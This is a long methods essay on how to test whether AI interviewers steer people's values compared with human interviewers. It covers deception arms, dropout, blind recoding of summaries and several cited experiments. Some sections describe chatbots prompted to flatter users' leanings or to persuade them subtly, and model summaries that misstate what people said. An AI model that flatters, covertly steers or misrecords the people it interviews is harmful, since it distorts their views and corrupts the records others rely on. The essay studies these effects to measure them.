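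Praise might strengthen the priorities people have already expressed, while a suggestion can introduce new ones. If most students think of family when they hear about work, most of their suggestions will push people in that direction. The experiment can't show whether either effect occurred, because nobody measured participants' attitudes before or after, and only a very large difference would have been visible in eleven interviews.

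The comparison shows that much else changes along with the interviewer. The AI interviews took an average of 22 minutes and the human ones 16. People spoke to their classmates but could type or speak to the AI, and most typed at least some of their answers because the speech recognition kept failing. Answers averaged 21 tokens among people who relied on typing, 63 among those who spoke to the AI throughout, and 33 in the human interviews. A researcher would therefore conclude that people say less to a machine if they compared the human interviews with typed AI interviews, and that people say more if they compared them with spoken ones.

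Wuttke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned German respondents to talk or type to an AI about migration, with no human interviewers. The voice system let both sides interrupt each other and the chat system didn't, so the researchers describe the result as a comparison between two systems rather than between speech and text. The voice interviewer's pace also needed adjusting, because some people in an early test felt that it cut in while they were still thinking, which a tactful human would have avoided.

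Warmth is harder to match than pace. A human interviewer hears the hesitation when the woman says that time with her daughter "probably" matters most, and may ask about it. According to Tirumala and colleagues, AI voice interviewers have so far converted speech to text before a model processes it, which loses the tone, and they are poor at expressing emotion. Using text chat for both interviewers removes tone of voice from the comparison, but then it no longer shows what a human interviewer can do in person.

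In the 2025 experiment, a classmate watched each interview with GPT-4 to note technical problems. This made it hard to compare how judged people felt with AI and human interviewers. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore could not test whether people open up more when no human is present.

### 70,000 job applications

The largest randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers comes from hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide and could tailor their follow-up questions.

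Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. They offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI arm and 8.70% in the human arm, a difference of 1.03 percentage points (95% interval about 0.5 to 1.6, calculated from the published figures). More applicants in the AI arm also started work and stayed for at least a month. These results don't show whether the AI changed what applicants wanted from a job, but the study illustrates how to build such a comparison and where one can go wrong.

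When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human. Comparing people who had picked their own interviewer would have made the AI look worse for that reason alone. Dropout could also have distorted the randomised comparison, since about 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. However, the main results include everyone assigned to the AI.

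About a quarter of applicants came to a recruitment office, where they either met a recruiter in person or took a phone call from the AI, so the setting differed as well as the interviewer. Everyone else was interviewed by phone, whether by a recruiter or the AI, and comparing those interviews comes closer to changing only the interviewer.

The scoring also weakens the comparison. Recruiters scored the interviews they had conducted, while AI interviews went to recruiters who had not taken part and knew that an AI had conducted them. Recruiters gave higher scores after AI interviews, perhaps because the AI had drawn out more useful information, but perhaps also because people judge conversations they remember having more harshly. A study of values avoids this problem if it measures the outcome with the shared final questionnaire rather than the interviewer's summary.

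The recruitment study also illustrates perceived judgement. In a follow-up survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI arm reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human arm. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so the exact figures are uncertain. All applicants knew that a human would review the interview and decide, so those in the AI arm still expected a human to judge them.

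In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel emphasise that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters'. Consistency helps a company compare applicants, but it doesn't reduce an interviewer's average influence. Suppose 40 human interviewers typically lean 0.21 points, each toward career or family at random. Their leans largely cancel, so their average will usually be within a few hundredths of a point of zero. If model A leans 0.21 points toward family, it does so in every interview, and interviewing more people won't cancel the lean.

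A search of recent preprints found no randomised experiment that compared AI and human interviewers and then measured people's values. Any estimate of how much more an AI interviewer shifts people's values than a human interviewer does is therefore a guess.

### Separating the questioner from the belief

In both experiments, people interviewed by an AI knew it was an AI. Jabarian and Henkel's agent identified itself at the start of the call, and participants in *Can AI interview?* knew which interviewer they had. Comparing AI and human interviewers therefore doesn't separate the effect of what the interviewer asked and said from the effect of what people believed about it.

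Researchers can separate the two by varying them independently. They randomly assign each person to a human or to model A, then tell the person, also at random, that the interviewer is a human or an AI. The conversation must be in writing, because a voice could reveal whether the interviewer is human. The invented averages below again assume that wanting to look like a good parent adds 0.10 to what people tell a human.

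| | Told "a person" | Told "an AI" | Effect of believing it is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 4.15 | 4.05 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 4.40 | 4.30 | 0.10 |
| Effect of the actual interviewer | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

An honest study contains only the 4.15 and the 4.30. The other two cells let researchers split the difference between them:

$$4.30 - 4.15 = \underbrace{(4.30 - 4.05)}_{0.25} - \underbrace{(4.15 - 4.05)}_{0.10} = 0.15$$

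The effects needn't be the same in both rows. Praise might have a larger effect when people think it comes from a person, and model A praises more often. If the people who thought model A was a person had averaged 4.50, the effect of the belief would be 0.20 with the model and 0.10 with a human, and the effect of the actual interviewer would be 0.35 or 0.25, depending on what people had been told. There would then be no unique way to divide the 0.15 between the effect of the belief and the effect of the interviewer.

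Two of the four cells require researchers to lie to participants about whether the interviewer is a human or a model. Telling participants that a human interviewer is a model is the worse lie, because they lose some privacy when a stranger reads every word, and they may say things only because they think no human is there. Participants who confide in a model they believe is a person may feel foolish when they learn the truth. An ethics committee would want a good reason for either lie, and would probably expect the researchers to explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their answers.

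Participants also have to believe any false statements about who is interviewing them. They may recognise a model by its speed, because it can write a flawless paragraph in three seconds and a human can't. If only 60% of people believed what the researchers told them, and the rest always recognised the interviewer, the measured effect of the belief would be 0.06 instead of 0.10. Slowing the model down helps, but it also removes speed, a real difference between the two interviewers, from the comparison.

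As with a scripted arm, a more honest version tells everyone that they will talk to either a person or an AI and will find out which after the final questionnaire. Much of the effect of people's beliefs about who is interviewing them then cancels. People will still form suspicions, which the researchers can ask about at the end. But the researchers shouldn't sort people by their guesses, because those who guessed "a person" may be the ones who found the interviewer warm. This version also can't measure how large the effect of the belief is.

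Whichever version researchers choose, they should tell all participants the same thing about who will read the transcript. Otherwise, participants who are told that an AI will interview them might also assume that no human will see their answers.

### Which humans?

"Human interviewers" can mean students trained in a ten-minute talk, survey staff who read out questions every day, or experts who conduct long, open interviews. Wuttke and colleagues (2026) write, in a summary of earlier work, that AI interviewers perform about as well as students but collect less rich data than experts.

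A richer interview doesn't necessarily steer people less. An expert might get the woman to talk about how rarely she saw her own father. That would make a better transcript, but it might also move her further toward family than a student's clumsy suggestion would. Suppose people average 4.26 after an interview with a student, 4.15 with a trained survey interviewer, 4.36 with an expert and 4.30 with Model A. The model's average is then 0.04 higher than the students', 0.15 higher than the survey interviewers' and 0.06 lower than the experts'. Both the size and the direction of the difference between AI and human interviewers therefore depend on whom the researchers hired.

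A useful report of the comparison would describe how the human interviewers were trained, how many interviews they had done and what they were free to change, because job titles don't give enough information. Olson and colleagues report that training for standardised interviewing varies widely between organisations, that few studies have evaluated whether training improves how interviewers ask questions, and that interviewers speed up as they gain experience.

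The number of interviewers also matters. With only three, the result may reflect those three people more than humans in general, however many participants each interviews. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* found that estimates of how much interviewers differ were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers, the usual number in the nine surveys it examined.

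With a large group of human interviewers, researchers can compare a model with the spread among humans as well as with their average. If human interviewers typically lean 0.21 points either way from an average of 4.15, model A at 4.30 is well within the ordinary range, and about a quarter of the humans would move people further toward family. Researchers could then fairly say that model A steers people like a somewhat family-minded human. They would first have to remove the effect of chance, since an interviewer who talked to only ten people can look extreme by luck.

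### When the practical choice is between people and a model

A group interviewed by humans is the right comparison for an organisation choosing between hiring interviewers and using a model. Jabarian and Henkel state this aim in their preregistration, the plan they filed before the experiment. They set out to study what follows when a human-AI conversation replaces one between humans.

For that purpose, most of the matching described above would be a mistake. The organisation should use the interviewers it would actually hire, with their usual training, and have them work by telephone if they normally do. It should tell people truthfully who is calling. The comparison should include any difference caused by the machine's speed or by people's relief at not talking to a stranger, and any change in who completes the interview, because switching would bring those effects too.

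Suppose a polling firm has asked the career and family question by telephone every year since 2005 and replaces its interviewers with model A in 2027. The average rises by 0.15, and a newspaper reports that the country has become more family-minded. The firm could prevent this misreading by randomly assigning people to human or model interviews for one year and subtracting the difference in averages from later results. It would not need to know whether the model or the human interviewers had been steering people. It would have to repeat the comparison if it changed the model, or if the human interviewers in the comparison were not the ones who had collected the earlier answers.

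## What does swapping in another model reveal?

If the polling firm later replaces model A with model B, its average could move again even though its topic guide stays the same. The firm can estimate this shift by randomly assigning people to one model or the other while keeping the prompt, topic and chat window fixed. The difference between the two averages is model-specific steering, plus the effect of any extra time if one model's interviews run longer.

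Whatever the models do alike cancels out. To see it, researchers need an arm without a live model, such as a scripted questionnaire. Let $\mu_m$ be the average final answer after an interview with model $m$, $\mu_s$ the average after the script, and $\bar{\mu}$ the average across all the models in the study. Then

$$\mu_m - \mu_s = \underbrace{(\bar{\mu} - \mu_s)}_{\text{shared part}} + \underbrace{(\mu_m - \bar{\mu})}_{\text{model-specific part}}$$

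In the invented example, people average 4.10 after the script, 4.30 after model A, 4.22 after model B and 4.12 after the third model. The three models together average 4.21, which is 0.11 above the script, so 0.11 is the part of the shift they share. Model A is 0.09 above the models' average, model B is about equal to it, and the third model is 0.09 below it. Researchers could measure these differences between models without the script, but they need it to measure the shared shift.

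Even with the script, the claim that "language models steer people toward family" is ambiguous. It could refer to the average shift of 0.11 or to the 0.02 shift common to all three models. A report should give both figures, because adding one unusual model can greatly change the smaller one.

### Three models and a fixed text

Rahman and colleagues compared three models with each other and with a text that people only read, so their experiment can estimate both parts. They preregistered the study, with 50 people in each arm. One dilemma was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old's stepfather wants him to study law instead of becoming a personal trainer. In the third, a 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from the sibling he cares for. Participants saw the dilemmas in different orders.

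The prompt called the model a "thinking partner" and didn't name any values. The screen labeled the model only as an "AI assistant", so people couldn't respond to a familiar brand. The readers saw their text in the same window, under the same label.

The table shows how much further each group moved toward personal focus than the readers did, measured right after the conversation. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested three models.

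| Model | Shift relative to readers | Standardised effect (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 0.429 points | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.384 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 0.312 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

The three shifts average 0.375 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.59 calculated from the published figures. Talking to one of these models therefore moved people's reported priorities further than reading did.

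Most of the change was in self-enhancement, the group of values that contains achievement and power, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers. Self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, fell in the adjusted scores, but the original ratings changed little. People had raised their ratings overall, so subtracting each person's higher average made concern for others look lower. The woman with the promotion could show the same pattern if she came to rate success more highly while caring about her daughter as much as before.

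Rahman and colleagues write that the pattern appeared independently with each model. The conversations were separate, but all three shifts are measured against the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to move 0.10 points less than readers generally would, every figure in the table is 0.10 too high. The three results are therefore weaker confirmation than three experiments with their own controls would be.

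One task later, when nobody used an AI, the groups that had talked to a model differed from the readers by only −0.062 to 0.083 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Those groups had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers had risen by another 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing. A study that followed only the people who talked to a model would have shown their partial return, but not that readers ended up in nearly the same place.

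### Did the models' own values cause the shift?

Rahman and colleagues suggest that different models may have shifted people in the same direction, which could happen if the models express similar values. Earlier tests found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. Companies also develop their models in overlapping linguistic and cultural environments.

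This fits the direction of the results, but so do explanations that have nothing to do with the models' values. No arm had a scripted or human exchange, and the conversations took longer than the reading. In all three dilemmas, the person asking for advice is the one whose personal plans are at stake. People who spend longer discussing whether the 18-year-old should follow his ambition may come to sympathise with him, and the same might happen if they talked to a friend or answered a list of written questions.

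A language model made the fixed text by merging the three models' restatements of each dilemma into one passage. If the models' way of restating a dilemma favours personal ambition, the readers received some of that influence too, and subtracting their average removes it from the reported shifts. Those shifts could therefore understate the models' influence compared with that of a text written by people, even though part of the shifts may come from conversation itself.

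People did reuse some of the model's wording in their advice. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's text with the messages they had received and with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the person's words that also appeared in the messages was five to seven percentage points higher for their own conversation. But people who reused more of the model's language did not shift their values more, so the reuse doesn't explain the shift.

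### Are the three models alike?

The gaps between the models were far smaller than the study could reliably detect. The widest gap measured right after the conversation was between ChatGPT and Gemini, with a 95% interval, calculated from the detection limit, of about −0.14 to 0.38. The data are therefore compatible with anything from Gemini moving people slightly further than ChatGPT to ChatGPT moving them more than twice as far as Gemini.

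With this much data, the researchers could have used an equivalence test to show that ChatGPT and Gemini were alike only if they had accepted differences of up to about 0.34 points. That margin is larger than Gemini's shift, so a model that didn't shift anyone's scores would also count as equivalent to Gemini. The order of the models is uncertain too. When the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores in another way, Gemini's shift became 0.392 and Claude's 0.378, which put Gemini ahead.

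The direction of change on Schwartz's circle was similar for all three models, within about 10 degrees. Each direction is uncertain by roughly 20 degrees either way, so this agreement would not be surprising even if the true directions differed somewhat.

The models behaved differently. After the same opening message, the median length of the first reply was 191 words for Claude, 151 for ChatGPT and 87 for Gemini. People who received more words did not shift further, but the study could have missed a modest relationship.

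A significant effect for one model but not another doesn't show that the models differ. To show that, researchers have to test the gap between them. For example, the study also measured how many distinct ideas each piece of advice covered. Compared with the readers' advice, advice became significantly more focused in the ChatGPT arm (a change of −0.064, p = 0.004) but not in the Claude arm (−0.029, p = 0.137). The gap between the two is only 0.035, and the study needed about 0.055 to detect a difference reliably, so these results don't establish an effect specific to ChatGPT.

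### Opposite instructions for one model

Giving one model opposite instructions makes it much more likely that the two versions will steer people differently. In the defence-spending experiment by Wise and colleagues, the two framed chatbots were prompted to persuade people in opposite directions by appealing to fiscal conservatism without using the term. People gave their preference before and after the chat on a scale from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). The intervals below are adjusted for the three comparisons between chatbots.

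| Chatbot | Average change | Difference from neutral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to argue for a decrease | −0.44 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.16) |
| Told to stay neutral | −0.25 | |
| Told to argue for an increase | +0.18 | +0.43 (0.09 to 0.78) |

People in the two persuasive arms ended 0.63 points further apart than they began (interval 0.26 to 0.99). Both arms had the same topic and the same kind of conversation, so apart from any effect of chance or of excluding some participants, this change must come from the instructions to steer people.

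Which chatbot looks more effective depends on the baseline. People moved further from their own starting points with the decrease chatbot (0.44) than with the increase chatbot (0.18). The increase chatbot looks more effective when both are compared with the neutral chatbot, and only its difference is statistically significant. The paper's summary reports a significant shift for both chatbots, which this comparison does not support.

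The neutral arm also weakens the claim that persuasion often backfired. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the decrease chatbot, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Chance could easily produce that difference. Wise and colleagues also count 32 of the 62 liberals in the increase arm as cases of backfire, but those 32 kept the same rating. Only 7 lowered theirs, about 11%, compared with 13% of the liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Some participants may have become more convinced of their original view without changing their rating, but the ratings provide little evidence that the chatbots pushed people away from the position they argued for.

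Opposite instructions show what a model can do when told to persuade, but not what it does when a company tells it only to interview people. Even the neutral chatbot was told to "steer the conversation subtly but remain neutral". Measuring the model's default behavior would require an arm with the ordinary interview prompt.

Opposed prompts are still useful as a check on a study that compares models. Suppose people average the same after model A and model B. Researchers could add two arms, one with model A instructed to favour career and one with it instructed to favour family. If those arms also average the same, the interviews may be too short to steer people or the questionnaire too insensitive to detect it, and the lack of a difference between the models means very little. If the two instructed arms average half a point apart, the study can at least detect steering of that size.

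### Varying the model and its style

A difference between two interviewers can come from the model or from how the prompt tells it to behave. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, varied the two independently. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Each of the 1,510 US participants faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, talk to a chatbot with an ordinary prompt, or talk to one prompted to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbot was also randomly assigned to run on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, which produced about 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and prompt.

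Like the crossed design for questions and comments, this design includes all four combinations, so it can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its style. An interview study could do the same by using two models, A and B, with a reserved and a warm version of each.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The chatbot with the ordinary prompt brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. With the more sycophantic prompt, the reduction was only 0.03, which is compatible with no effect. Both chats had to last between 2.5 and 4 minutes, so merely having a conversation can't explain the difference between 0.22 and 0.03. Rahman and colleagues' comparison with readers couldn't rule out that explanation.

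Comparing plain averages would have missed nearly all of this. With the ordinary prompt, people who had leaned toward a higher choice moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and people who had leaned toward a lower one moved up by 0.10. If the two groups were the same size, these shifts would nearly cancel out in the overall average, so researchers need to know each person's starting position to detect them.

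The transcripts alone would also have been misleading, because people moved toward the middle after chats that favored their existing views. Conlon and Schwardmann listed considerations for each side of every decision and had another model record which of them the chatbot raised. With the ordinary prompt, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's leaning. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the chats would drive the two sides apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a slanted conversation contained information people had overlooked, and they found that it made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution.

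The same kind of count could show whether all three models in Rahman and colleagues' conversations raised more considerations in favor of personal ambition, as the explanation based on shared values implies, though it couldn't show that those considerations influenced anyone.

### Counting leading questions

Interviewers can also differ in how often they ask leading questions. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) counted these questions in interviews that five AI interviewers held with 450 people. Each interview was about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. They defined a leading question as one that suggests a desired answer, contains an assumption or steers the participant. "Is time with your daughter what matters most?" would probably qualify, because it suggests an answer to the woman.

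A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each of the interviewer's turns in the context of the surrounding conversation. Three people with experience in qualitative research also rated excerpts to check the model's judgments. Across five measures of interviewer behaviour, including leading questions, the human raters agreed with one another at 0.62 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with the median human rating at 0.60 to 0.80. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, although all of them disagree fairly often.

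All five interviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, but they behaved very differently because they had different prompts and different software for deciding what to ask next. InterviewGPT tended to repeat a question when it had not received a sufficient answer, and one participant complained of getting the same question six times. LLMRoleplay worked through every subtopic and asked for specific examples. If a comparison of two companies' interviewing products found that one steered people more, the model might not be the cause. Researchers who want to isolate the model's effect have to keep both the prompt and the surrounding software the same.

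A count of leading questions measures what an interviewer does, not whether anyone's values change. Ivey and colleagues recorded participants' answers and their experience of the interview but did not measure changes in values. The count also leaves out which answer each question suggests. Model A might ask ten questions that suggest family, while model B asks five that suggest family and five that suggest career. Both would score ten, but only model A's questions all push the same way. A study of steering would need to record the suggested answers as well as the count.

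Ivey and colleagues also ran the five interviewers on simulated participants, which were language models with invented personalities and memories. The results for leading questions correlated strongly with those from the human interviews. Each interviewer questioned the same simulated people, which removes one source of chance differences. Researchers could use this method to test twenty models cheaply and choose a few contrasting ones for a study with people. However, the human interviews all used one underlying model, so the evidence shows that simulations can distinguish between interviewer designs but doesn't test whether they can distinguish between models.

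### Which version of which model?

The models behind the product names "ChatGPT" and "Claude" change. Rahman and colleagues report which versions they used, and they gave all three models the same randomness setting. They supplied their own prompt and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. Their results apply to those versions with that prompt, and people using a company's own app may get a different version with different instructions.

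Wise and colleagues name GPT-4-turbo as their model in one place and GPT-4o in another, which leaves it unclear what they used. They also collected their data in two sessions about seven weeks apart. If the model changed between sessions, random assignment within each session would still keep the chatbots comparable, but the results would combine two models. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by saving the exact model version with every transcript. They should also run all arms over the same days, so that a news event can't affect only the people who talked to model B.

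Even when the model versions are fixed, a single prompt can favour one model. A team that develops its interview prompt on model A will remove the faults it notices in model A's interviews, while model B's interviews may have faults that nobody has corrected. Testing both models with several prompts that differ only in wording shows whether the gap between the models depends on the wording. A company that would adjust the prompt for whichever model it bought should instead compare the models using their adjusted prompts. The difference would then come from the combination of model and prompt.

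### Can a few models stand for all of them?

If three models learned from similar material, the fact that they move people the same way is weaker evidence about models in general than it seems. Suppose three human interviewers, all trained by the same person, each lead people to report valuing family more. Their agreement might reflect their teacher rather than anything about interviewers in general. If Rahman and colleagues are right that overlapping training environments gave their three models the same lean, those models are poor evidence about a fourth that developed under different influences.

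Researchers can learn about other models by examining what they write, which is much cheaper than recruiting people for each one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and rated the first replies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and the version with the flattering prompt was far more so. This is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot's level of sycophancy was typical.

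They also expect other models to have similar effects on people. In their experiment, the two sides converged less on tasks where the chatbot's first reply gave more support to the person's leaning. But that pattern comes from comparing tasks and prompts, with two models from one company. Two models could give the same share of supporting considerations and still affect people differently, for instance because one explains them better. A model that is about as sycophantic as most may also have unusual views on career and family.

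It therefore makes sense for a study of shared steering to use models with as little in common as possible, such as models from companies in different countries that trained them on different mixes of languages. If these models still move people equally far toward personal focus, it becomes less likely that a common training influence explains the shift and more likely that having any conversation does. A scripted or human arm could then test whether any conversation has this effect. If the models move people in different directions, the original three probably agreed because of something they had in common.

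As with human interviewers, recruiting more people for the same three models would not make up for having so few of them.

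## What should be measured, and does a shift mean distortion?

In nearly all the comparisons so far, people answer the same fixed questions at the end, whoever interviewed them. Those answers show whether the interview changed the priorities people report. But organisations that interview thousands of people often rely on a model's classification or summary of each conversation, as Anthropic did, and a summary can be wrong about someone even if their priorities haven't changed.

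### The person and the record

Suppose model A's questions move the woman with the promotion toward family. She rates herself 5 on the final question instead of 4, and the summary correctly reports what she said. Now suppose she would have answered 4 either way, but the model writes "family comes first" after a balanced conversation. The interview changed the woman only in the first case, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases if they use the summary as their outcome.

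To detect a change in the person, researchers need an instrument that the interviewer doesn't run, such as a questionnaire with fixed wording and a fixed scoring rule. They still need a comparison group, because the interview can affect the answers that follow it. In the 2026 study by Wuttke and colleagues, everyone talked to an AI about migration and then answered standard survey questions on the same topic. The researchers acknowledge that the interview had primed people for the survey, and recommend randomising the order in future to measure how much.

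Researchers can check the model's summaries by having several people recode the transcripts blind. Each coder reads a conversation without seeing the summary or knowing which model was the interviewer, then writes down the person's priorities. If the summary lists family but most coders write down career, the summary probably misrepresents the conversation.

One weakness is that coders disagree, so a single coder isn't enough. They can disagree even about which topics came up in a conversation. Ivey and colleagues had a model and human annotators identify which topics from the interview guide came up in each excerpt. The number of topics on both lists, divided by the number on at least one list, averaged 0.69.

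Blind coding is also easy to compromise. Wuttke and colleagues had a model split the transcripts into 16,034 segments and suggest a label for each. Two trained researchers then checked the labels. The researchers agreed on the topic 84.9% of the time, but coders who start from the same suggestion may agree partly because neither bothers to change it.

Recoding also can't detect steering that happened earlier in the conversation. If a leading question got the woman to say "family", a blind coder will write "family" too, and the summary will look accurate.

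The woman can also check the summary herself, and she knows things about her priorities that no coder can see. But Barari and colleagues' survey suggested that people accept summaries too easily. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month and then spent two hours examining what a model had inferred about them. The model's predictions of their questionnaire answers were only moderately accurate, tending to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Thirteen of the 20 still left convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn that people may rely too much on the AI's explanations, and a summary is hard to reject when it quotes the person's own words.

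A comparison group makes such approval easier to interpret. Geiecke and Jaravel asked people how well their AI interview captured their views. They also randomly assigned some people to write in open text fields instead, and had them rate their own text in the same way. A stricter test would be to show some participants a summary with their top two priorities swapped. If 30% of them accepted it, acceptance of the real summaries would be much weaker evidence that those summaries were accurate.

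### When the model moves and the person doesn't

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured the stances of both sides in debates between people and GPT-4o. Each of 266 US adults first rated one of 50 controversial proposals, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Two groups then debated the proposal for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their view. For one of these groups, the prompt also included each person's personal details and earlier answers. The control group read a fixed statement opposing their view, could search the web, and spent at least ten minutes reflecting.

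The table gives the average change on a five-point scale, ignoring its direction.

| Group | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | 0 (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

In the paper, debating with the chatbot changed people's ratings little more than reading and reflecting did, which is a narrower finding than its conclusion that opinions barely shifted. The standard chatbot added 0.12 points (95% interval about −0.22 to 0.46, calculated from the published standard error) and the personalised one 0.18 (−0.19 to 0.54). The ratings of people who read and reflected changed by 0.75, but some of that is noise, because a person who answers 3 and then 4 for no particular reason adds a full point to the total. The measure also can't show whether people moved toward the chatbot's side.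 The stated group sizes add up to 249, while the paper says it analysed 259 people, so the exact figures need some caution.

The model's rating changed more than the person's. The researchers set the model's starting position in the prompt, then gave it the finished conversation and asked it to rate the proposal. In 44 of the 84 standard conversations, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the model moved, compared with 22 where the person moved more. The paper also reports that personalisation amplified the model's shift, from 1.19 to 1.48, but a rough interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.62, which includes zero.

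An interviewer has no side to defend, so these shifts may not be the same size in interviews, but the risk to measurement remains. Suppose researchers ask model A to rank the woman's priorities after each of her answers, and "family" overtakes "career" halfway through. They can't tell from the model's output alone whether she changed her mind or the model adapted to the tone of her last few messages. A company has the same problem if it infers a customer's values from the advice its model ends up giving her.

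### What an average leaves out

The average can stay the same even if an interview changes everyone's answer. In this invented example, the columns show how the same four people would answer, on the scale from 1 (career) to 7 (family), after a script and after interviews with three different models.

| | Script | Agreeable model | Moderating model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
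| Person 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 2.55 | 0.71 | 1.58 |

Each model moves every person by one point, and the average is always 4. The agreeable model supports whatever each person already leans toward, so the answers spread out. Explaining one's opinion may have also spread answers out slightly in the Ohio State experiment. The moderating model raises the other side with everyone, so the answers move closer together. Researchers can detect both patterns by comparing the standard deviations of the arms, or by using a pretest to see which way each person leaned.

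The erratic model changes neither the average nor the spread. This could happen if the model asked persons 1 and 3 about their weekends and persons 2 and 4 about their ambitions. Researchers would find the effect only by comparing people who got different questions, and they would have to assign the questions at random to be sure of the cause.

The average size of the change, which Jiang and colleagues used, is one point for all three models. In a real study, this average would also include random changes, so only the amount above the control group's average is evidence of steering.

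### Measuring again later

A questionnaire right after the interview also can't show whether a change lasts. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the difference between the conversation groups and the readers had largely disappeared one task later. A talk about weekends might similarly make the woman think more about family for an hour without changing what she would say next month.

A temporary shift can still leave a lasting error in the record. If the model writes its summary while family is at the front of her mind, the company's data will still list "family" long after she has gone back to "career". Organisations that store summaries should therefore care about the immediate effect. The delayed effect matters more if the concern is AI changing people's values.

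Participants in every arm should answer the delayed questionnaire, including arms without an interview. Some people may repeat their immediate answers to be consistent. Researchers can check for this by having a random half of each arm answer only the delayed questionnaire. The main drawback of waiting is that some people don't come back.

### People who don't finish

Losing participants does more harm when some arms lose more than others. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 317 people to a voice interview, 376 to a text interview and 346 to a choice between the two. The analysis included only 571 of these 1,039 people. About a quarter were excluded because the researchers couldn't match their interviews to their surveys. Matching relied on a code that participants entered by hand. Others never started the interview or gave fewer than five replies.

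Dropout was concentrated among people assigned to voice. The researchers think technical problems and the effort of speaking put them off. Only 56% of voice respondents reported no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of text respondents. When people had a choice, 72% picked text. Counting people who were assigned a format and people who chose one, 52% of voice participants and 57% of text participants were included in the analysis. That gap probably understates the problem among people assigned to voice, because those who chose it may have been more willing to finish.

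The researchers limit their favourable findings about the interview experience to people who completed the interview. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own respondents, 47% of whom said they felt less pressure than with a human researcher. People who felt under pressure may have left before they were asked about it.

Comparing only those who finish can create a difference out of nothing. Suppose an interview has no effect on anyone. Half of the 100 people in the interview arm are career-minded and would answer 3, and the other half are family-minded and would answer 5. Twenty of the career-minded people are busy and quit. The average among those who remain is

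$$\frac{30 \times 3 + 50 \times 5}{80} = 4.25$$

The script takes three minutes and nobody quits, so that arm averages 4.00. Some of the people who put career first quit the interview, and their absence alone makes the interview seem to have moved people 0.25 toward family. Random assignment made the two original groups of 100 alike, but it can't make the 80 people who finished the interview comparable to the 100 who finished the script.

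Researchers can avoid this with what medical researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they finished. To do this, they also have to send the final questionnaire to people who quit the interview, and pay them for answering it. In the example, the 20 who left would answer 3, and the arm's average would be 4.00 again.

This analysis estimates the effect of offering people an interview. If 20% quit before the first question and the interview shifts everyone else's reported values by 0.30, the arms will differ by 0.24. Dividing by the 80% who took part recovers the 0.30, but only if the interview has no effect on those who quit. That is doubtful for someone who leaves after six questions about her daughter, because those questions may already have changed the values she reports.

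Some people will skip the final questionnaire too. Researchers can then calculate how much the missing answers could change the arm's average. If the 20 people who quit never reply, their answers could be anything from 1 to 7, so the average lies between 3.60 and 4.80. If a pretest suggests that they would all answer between 2 and 4, the range narrows to between 3.80 and 4.20. Both ranges include the true average of 4.00, whereas the average among finishers alone is 4.25.

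Preventing dropout is easier than correcting for it. Researchers can have everyone test their microphone and open the chat window first, so that people with technical problems leave before they are randomly assigned to an arm. The results then apply only to people whose equipment works. Wuttke and colleagues also recommend linking the interview to the survey automatically, which would have saved many of the cases they lost.

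### Could the shift be a clarification?

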